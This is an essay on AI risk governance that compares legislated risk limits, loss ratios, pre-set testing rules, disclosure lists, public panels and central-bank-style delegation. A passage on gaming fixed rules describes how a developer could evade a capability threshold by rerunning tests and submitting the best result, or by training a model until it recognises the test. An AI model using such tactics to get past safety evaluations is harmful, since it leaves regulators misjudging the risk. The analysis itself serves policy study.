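Competition can push a company's choices in the same direction because the company bears the losses from waiting. Suppose an unsafe release would cause society 100 times as much loss as a needless delay. If the developer would bear all of the loss from the delay but only a tenth of the loss from the unsafe release, its own loss ratio is 10 instead of 100. A decision-maker with society's loss ratio would release a model with up to about a 1% chance of being unsafe, while the developer would accept up to 9%. If a rival's launch then doubled the developer's loss from delay, the developer would accept up to 17%.

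The developer would also want less evidence than society would. Under Kaur's rule, with even odds beforehand and an unsafe failure rate of 1%, the developer would accept 458 trials without a failure, while society would want 915. Even honest engineers might stop testing a little earlier, accept a slightly smaller margin and settle for slightly weaker safeguards, each time for a respectable technical reason.

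Regulators probably have the opposite incentive. Officials who permit a chemical that turns out to be harmful may get the blame, while manufacturers and their customers pay most of the cost of a needless ban. This may help explain why so much of the leakage in chemical and nuclear regulation was towards strictness. Incentives do not decide every case. EPA proposed a more lenient formaldehyde limit in 2025, and in 2026 OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to sell. But in aviation the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, as Ziosi and colleagues note, whereas an AI developer usually sets its own standard, chooses the tests and loses revenue while it delays a release.

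### Which cases support the strong form

Most of the AI cases cannot test the strong form of the claim, because no legislature had set a risk limit that experts' methods could override. Technical staff had to decide what "robust", "sufficiently minimize" and "acceptable" required, and those decisions largely determined how much risk was accepted. These cases do not show that experts would have had as much influence under a numerical limit.

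Chemical regulation best supports the strong form of the claim. Assuming that a chemical causes cancer only above a certain dose can change the permitted dose 100-fold under the same statute, and two competent agencies differed 1,000-fold over bisphenol A. Politicians would seldom disagree by more than that about how much risk to accept.

The nuclear case supports the strong form's claim that technical choices can greatly change the level of risk accepted, but not its claim that experts control that level. The limit on large releases may be more than 30,000 times stricter than the health objective behind it. But because the commissioners had published that objective, their staff could tell that an earlier guideline was too strict. Even experts with that much influence can be overruled if someone checks their work against a published numerical objective.

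Confidence levels support only the weak form, because moving from 80% to 95% has less than a twofold effect and a regulator can publish the level it requires, as the FDA did. Test budgets also support only the weak form at present, because a sevenfold change in the measured time horizon is well within the range of political disagreement and evaluators can detect it by retesting.

Anthropic's burden of proof strongly affected how it treated Claude Opus 4. But a legislature could set the burden of proof in one sentence without understanding the tests, so this case also fits the weak form. Politicians would find it much harder to control a developer that makes all four of the lenient team's choices itself, under a standard without a number, while its rivals are releasing models.

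## Proposals for keeping goals and methods apart

Politicians can keep control of the accepted risk most directly by specifying it as a number. They could also set the standard of proof, write rules for the experts in advance, make companies disclose their value judgements or involve the public in the assessment. Defenders of delegation to experts point out that central banks also make important choices of method, and that the public can still judge the banks by their results.

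### A limit on risk set by politicians

Koessler and colleagues suggest that a regulator set a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. Experts would then use threat models to find the level of AI ability at which the risk exceeds that limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

A risk limit stated in a common unit, such as expected deaths per year, would govern three choices that companies now make using words such as "acceptable" and "robust": where to put the capability threshold, how strong the safeguards must be and how much residual risk may remain. It would also let a regulator treat different dangers consistently. Without a common unit, a company might hold back a model expected to cause one death a year through cyberattacks and release another expected to cause ten through biology, because nobody had compared the two thresholds. If the limit is on record before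 anyone estimates the risk, a company cannot see its estimate before deciding what is acceptable.

Politicians would have a lot to decide about acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a review of safety limits in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The limits cover activities as different as transporting dangerous substances in Britain and operating tunnels in Switzerland, so they don't show disagreement about a single activity. Still, the highest limit is 100,000 times the lowest, a far larger gap than the factor of 335 between the lenient and strict teams in the invented cyberattack example. Dutch nuclear regulators also build in an aversion to large accidents by requiring that an accident with ten times as many deaths be 100 times less likely, a kind of rule that a legislature could adopt without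 knowing how a reactor works.

A legislature that set a limit for AI risk would also have to say whether it applied to each kind of catastrophe or to all of them combined. American regulators of rocket launches used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic releases and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. This raised the total only slightly, from 90 to 100 in a million, but an operator whose only danger was debris could now impose more than three times as much risk.

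The estimate that experts compare with the limit is the weak point, because it depends heavily on judgement and a limit gives companies a reason to produce low figures. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the work. For a biological attack, separate assessors could judge how much a model helps with coming up with the idea and with acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the pathogen. No assessor could then aim for a convenient total. But if the total is the product of the five answers and each is 20% too low, the total will be only about a third of what it should be. Regulators might therefore need to use outside assessors or make their own estimates.

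Because the estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. A company could keep its capability threshold even when the estimated risk exceeded the limit, because it had good reasons to distrust the estimate or because the model's benefits were large. The caveat is sensible, but it restores much of the discretion that the limit was meant to remove, since anyone entitled to call an estimate unreliable can set the limit aside. Even with a limit, experts still choose the test budget, the confidence level and the safety margin.

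### A loss ratio set by law

A legislature could influence the confidence level and the sample size by stating how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. Koessler and colleagues say that any risk limit involves a value judgement about how to balance missed dangers against false alarms, and they favour a wider safety margin where the harm is serious and irreversible. In Kaur's formula, the strength of evidence required depends on this loss ratio, the prior odds and the failure rate that counts as unsafe.

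Those other two quantities could still make the law ineffective. Suppose the law sets the loss ratio at 100 and a company treats a failure rate of 1% as unsafe. If the company starts from even odds, it needs 915 trials without a failure. If it says it was already 90% sure that the model was acceptable, it needs 478, and if it says 99%, it needs two. The law would therefore have to fix the starting odds as well, perhaps by requiring even odds unless the regulator accepted evidence for better ones. It would also have to define "unsafe", because a rate of 0.1% would require about ten times as many trials. If the law set all three numbers, a company would have little discretion left.

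To choose the ratio, legislators would need to weigh possible deaths against the benefits lost through delay. Maritime regulators made a similar comparison when they calculated aviation's benefit per death caused, using company revenue to measure benefit, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would suit AI, because revenue may not reflect benefits such as fundamental scientific advances. A single ratio would also fit some models badly, because a month's delay harms society more if the model designs vaccines than if it writes advertisements.

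A loss ratio does not correct for weak elicitation, since even a long run of failures proves little if each attempt had a small token budget.

### Rules adopted before the assessment

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the United Nations' food and health agencies run jointly, sets international food standards. It separates risk assessors, who sit on expert panels, from risk managers, who are the Commission and its committees. Under its *Working Principles for Risk Analysis* (2003), the managers should consult the assessors and other interested parties, then establish a "risk assessment policy" before the assessment starts. The policy defines, for example, which exposure situations the assessors should consider. The assessors must report their assumptions, how those assumptions affect the result, and any minority opinions. The managers are responsible for deciding what to do about the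 remaining uncertainty.

Millstone (2020) considers this an important innovation because Codex recognised that assessments depend on non-scientific assumptions and gave those assumptions a name. But the Red Book's committee also acknowledged such assumptions and wanted guidelines to settle them in advance, so he goes too far in saying that Codex and its member states implicitly rejected the Red Book's model. The bigger difference is that the committee wanted an expert board to draft the guidelines, whereas Codex gives the task to the managers.

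Every institution that assesses risks has a risk-assessment policy and can choose only whether to make it explicit, according to *Risk-assessment policies*, by Millstone and colleagues (2008), which examined practice at Codex and in the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and Argentina. WHO's *Paper by Millstone et al. (2008)* (2009) notes differences between the study's text and the practice of one Codex expert committee, so the study may be less reliable on how particular bodies work than on this general point.

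An AI regulator could use the same method to settle more of the choices about testing than a risk limit or a loss ratio would. Before any company tested a model, the regulator could publish rules on which kind of attacker's resources the test must match, how many attempts to make, what level of confidence to require and how to score refusals. Under such rules, OpenAI would not have decided for itself how to count GPT-6 Astra's refusals.

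A procedural rule can itself determine how much risk is accepted. The Codex Alimentarius Commission says that when there is evidence of a risk to health but the data are insufficient, it should not draw up a standard, though it may consider a code of practice. An AI regulator that copied this rule could respond to a poorly understood danger only with voluntary guidance. Anthropic did the opposite when it gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections as a precaution. Legislators who approved the Codex wording as good scientific practice might not notice that they had also decided who bears the burden of proof.

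Companies can also game fixed rules. Tucker (2016), in *The Design and Governance of Financial Stability Regimes*, describes how financial firms reshape their business to escape regulation, and argues that enforcement becomes extremely difficult if regulators rely heavily on detailed rules. Suppose an AI rule requires safeguards for any model that breaks into a test network on at least three of 20 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 15% has a 40% chance of succeeding fewer than three times. If the company may run the test three times and submit its best result, the chance of avoiding the safeguards rises to 79%. The regulator can forbid reruns, but a determined company will look for another way around the rule, for example by training the model on similar tasks until it recognises the test.

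A regulator can make gaming harder by fixing the principle and keeping the details flexible. For example, a requirement to "match what a criminal gang could spend" would keep up with falling prices, unlike a requirement to "use 10 million tokens". The regulator could also publish the scoring rules but keep the test questions secret. But more flexible wording gives more power to the people who interpret it. Tucker sees this dilemma in finance, where replacing rules with judgement could leave unelected regulators checked only by unelected judges.

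Rules also can't be written for choices that nobody has foreseen. *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (Majone, 1998) uses tax law to show that politicians can master detail when they want to. But agreement becomes harder to reach as legislation becomes more specific, and time spent refining one law is not available for another. Regulators could limit the burden by requiring experts to refer an unforeseen choice to an official only if it would change the outcome. The pathologists who examined the dioxin rats could then have settled most doubtful slides themselves, while the scoring of Astra's refusals would have gone to an official, because it determined whether the model was over the threshold.

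### A public list of value judgements

Martino Lena would leave the choices with companies but make them visible. The EU's AI Office would maintain a public list of the steps at which a developer has to make a value judgement, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after its release. For each step, developers would record their decisions and the principles behind them. The common list would let the Office see where companies agree, which company is regularly an outlier and why. The Office could compile a first version of the list from published safety reports, without waiting for the companies.

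This proposal could cover every kind of instrument choice, including some a legislature would never think of, but it would not control any of them. When OpenAI published both of Astra's biology scores, readers could see how much the scoring rule mattered, but OpenAI still decided whether to release the model. Disclosure changes the accepted risk only if someone with authority over the release uses the disclosed information. Companies can also withhold the most useful evidence for commercial or security reasons, as Anthropic did when METR assessed how fast the company's research was accelerating.

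To show how much each decision matters, a company would have to report its results under several assumptions, as Betz wanted scientists to do, and not just list the decisions. The number of results could overwhelm a legislator. Ten choices with two options each give 1,024 combinations, and Martino Lena estimates that there are dozens of choices.

A shorter report would often be enough. The company could calculate the risk under one standard set of assumptions, change each of the ten in turn, and add the most lenient and the strictest combinations, for 13 results in total. In the example of the two teams, a legislator would see that the safeguard standard changed the risk tenfold and the confidence level less than twofold, and could focus the debate on safeguards. Changing one assumption at a time can miss overlaps, such as a margin that matters less after a thorough test. The 13 results also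 wouldn't reveal a type of harm that the company had left out.

### Letting the public into the assessment

In 1996 the National Research Council returned to the division between assessing and managing risk that it had recommended in the Red Book. Its report *Understanding Risk* concerns risk characterization, the step that turns an assessment into something decision-makers can use. *Understanding Risk* describes this step as full of complex value judgements, and calls for dialogue between technical experts and the people a decision affects, who may know things the experts do not. In a passage that Consumer Reports quotes, the committee still considered the division useful for protecting scientists from political pressure. It objected to a rigid version because analysis alone cannot provide the understanding a decision needs.

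The National Academies committee proposed that analysis and deliberation alternate throughout the work. Its report lists the points where participants should influence the experts' judgements, including formulating the problem, selecting the outcomes to study and gathering information. They would then have a say in the choices that numerical rules handle worst. Residents near a nuclear plant might have asked about contaminated land, which the American safety goals largely left out. For AI, members of the public could say which attackers worry them most, or how many biology students' questions they would let a filter block to stop one more attempt at misuse.

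The evidence that this works is thin. The National Academies acknowledge that many of their examples were not carefully evaluated and that success is not clearly defined. They also take concerns about cost and practicality seriously, and recommend matching the process to the decision. AI companies release models too often for a citizens' panel to deliberate on each one, and the details of a biological weapons test are not safe to share. A panel could more plausibly help write the general rules every year or two, as a Codex-style risk assessment policy.

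AI experts like the idea of shared decisions. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 people from government, business, universities and civil society, surveyed in autumn 2024. Respondents rated statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

| Who should set thresholds for advanced AI | Average rating |
|---|---|
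| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together, for example with governments setting outer bounds | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone for now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

Respondents were neutral about having governments set the outer bounds and companies set individual thresholds, the option closest to the goal-instrument split. Their average response to making a risk threshold a strict rule for decisions was exactly neutral, mainly because they distrusted the estimates. They agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay under them (1.44). They also agreed (1.20) that thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once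 people treat it as a target.

The survey is limited as evidence for panels. Fewer than half of those invited took part, and most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts. People who advise governments through such networks may be inclined to favour panels. Respondents also supported some kinds of outside influence more than others. They rated input from researchers at 1.43 but input from the general public at only 0.66, and some doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much. A panel of the kind they preferred would spread the value judgement among more interests, but voters could not remove its members.

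Supporters of shared decisions also disagree about who should take part. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, want government, academia and civil society to set the thresholds, and do not count bodies funded almost entirely by leading AI developers as independent. The survey's panels would include the companies. Because companies know the most about their models but also gain the most from a lenient threshold, they could supply evidence to a panel without having a vote.

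### Why delegation works for central banks

Majone argues that politicians delegate mainly to make their promises credible. A government that faces an election may break a promise whose benefits arrive later. For example, once a water company has laid its pipes, politicians may try to win votes by forcing prices below cost, and a company that expects this will not invest. An independent regulator can keep the promise because its officials do not stand for election. The same reasoning applies to AI safety, where a minister might relax a limit to let a popular product launch before an election. More political control over methods would give ministers more opportunities to do this.

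Central banks have considerable freedom to choose their methods, including which price index to watch, how quickly to bring inflation back to target and which forecasts to believe. These choices can change the goal itself. If one index rises 0.3 percentage points a year faster than another, a bank that holds the slower one to 2% allows 2.3% on the faster one. After 20 years, prices on the faster index will be about 6% higher than if the bank had held that index to 2%. Tucker notes that in the euro area and the United States, central bankers even define "price stability" themselves. Majone explains that European governments disagreed too much about inflation to set a precise target for the European Central Bank, though he thought they could still have made the bank more accountable.

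This freedom is tolerable because, as Debelle observed, the public can check the results against a target. Anyone can also calculate the losses caused by the bank's choice of index. Majone calls accountability by results one of the main sources of legitimacy for independent agencies, and says such accountability requires a strict commitment to specific objectives. Tucker adds that monetary officials can recognise a mistake and correct it. If wages and prices rise after the economy runs short of spare capacity, they know that their policy was too loose.

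### Rare catastrophes and missed targets

Tucker argues that officials who guard against financial crises are not in the same position. They do not yet know which figures would show that their policy was too weak. The costs of a fragile financial system may stay hidden until a crisis, and the authorities may be tempted to tolerate evasion while times are good. In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018) concludes that the standard defence of central bank independence is insufficient for the powers that central banks acquired after 2008.

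It is even harder to check whether experts have met a target for AI catastrophes. Suppose a legislature limits the yearly chance of a catastrophe to 1 in 1,000, but the experts' methods allow 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is then about 90%, compared with 99% if the experts had met the limit. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore very weak evidence about which risk people were living with. It would take about 330 such years for the record to favour the lower risk by 20 to 1. A single catastrophe would be much stronger evidence that the experts had missed the target, but it would come too late for the people it harmed.

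Tucker would have politicians "choose or bless" a standard of resilience, but he does not conclude that they should run financial regulation. The standard states how severe a shock the financial system must be able to withstand. It depends on society's tolerance for crises, which he treats as a political question, and on a model of how losses spread and a view of how often shocks occur, which he treats as scientific questions. He wants all three to be explicit. European politicians do something like this when they write international bank standards into EU law.

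An equivalent standard for AI would specify an attack that a model's safeguards must withstand. A legislature could borrow the EU code's definition of the ten-person team that might try to steal a model, and require safeguards to withstand the same team's attempts at misuse. Inspectors could then stage the attack to check whether a company had complied, without waiting for a disaster. Experts would still have to estimate how likely a stronger attacker was, so the actual risk could be higher or lower than legislators believed.

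Regulators can also look for smaller failures that happen often enough to count. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and minor harms. A legislature could turn Anthropic's forecast of how often a serious bypass would be available into a limit of, say, 36 days a year. A careless company would exceed the limit within months, and voters could hear about it. But a company that counted its own bypasses could meet the limit by searching for them less, so outsiders would have to do the counting. The link between days of exposure and the chance of a catastrophe would remain a matter of judgement.

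### Experts who answer for their value judgements

A government could also stop trying to separate goals from methods, accept that experts make value judgements and hold them answerable for those judgements. Majone stops short of this because he thinks only elected politicians should settle serious conflicts of values, but he describes most of the mechanisms that such a system would need. He thinks the simplest and most effective way to make regulators accountable is to require them to give reasons for their decisions, because courts, rival experts and the public can then examine those reasons. By contrast, according to a critic he cites, English law encouraged British regulators of privatised utilities not to state clear criteria or reasons, since this kept the courts from reviewing their decisions.

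Requiring experts to give reasons works better for rare catastrophes than holding them accountable for results, because outsiders can examine an argument before anything goes wrong. The requirement also covers choices nobody foresaw. A pathologist could explain after the fact why a doubtful growth counted as a tumour, and an AI regulator could state the loss ratio behind its decision to allow a release. However, once experts admit to making value judgements, politicians have more reason to appoint people who share their values. Opponents may then dismiss the whole assessment as politics, even the parts based on good evidence.

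Someone must also be able to overrule the experts. In Germany, the economics minister can approve a merger that the competition authority has blocked, but must first obtain the opinion of another independent body. Because this interference is public, it is politically damaging, and Majone reports that ministers rarely do it. An agency lacks independence if overruling it is too easy and loses legitimacy if overruling it is too hard. AI companies already give some reasons for their decisions, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports, but no legislature has delegated these decisions to them, and the White House accord gives no official the power to reverse them.

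Timing would matter more for AI than for mergers, because a government can break up a merged company, at some expense, but cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The regulator would have to publish its reasons before a developer releases a downloadable model, early enough for the minister to read them and object.
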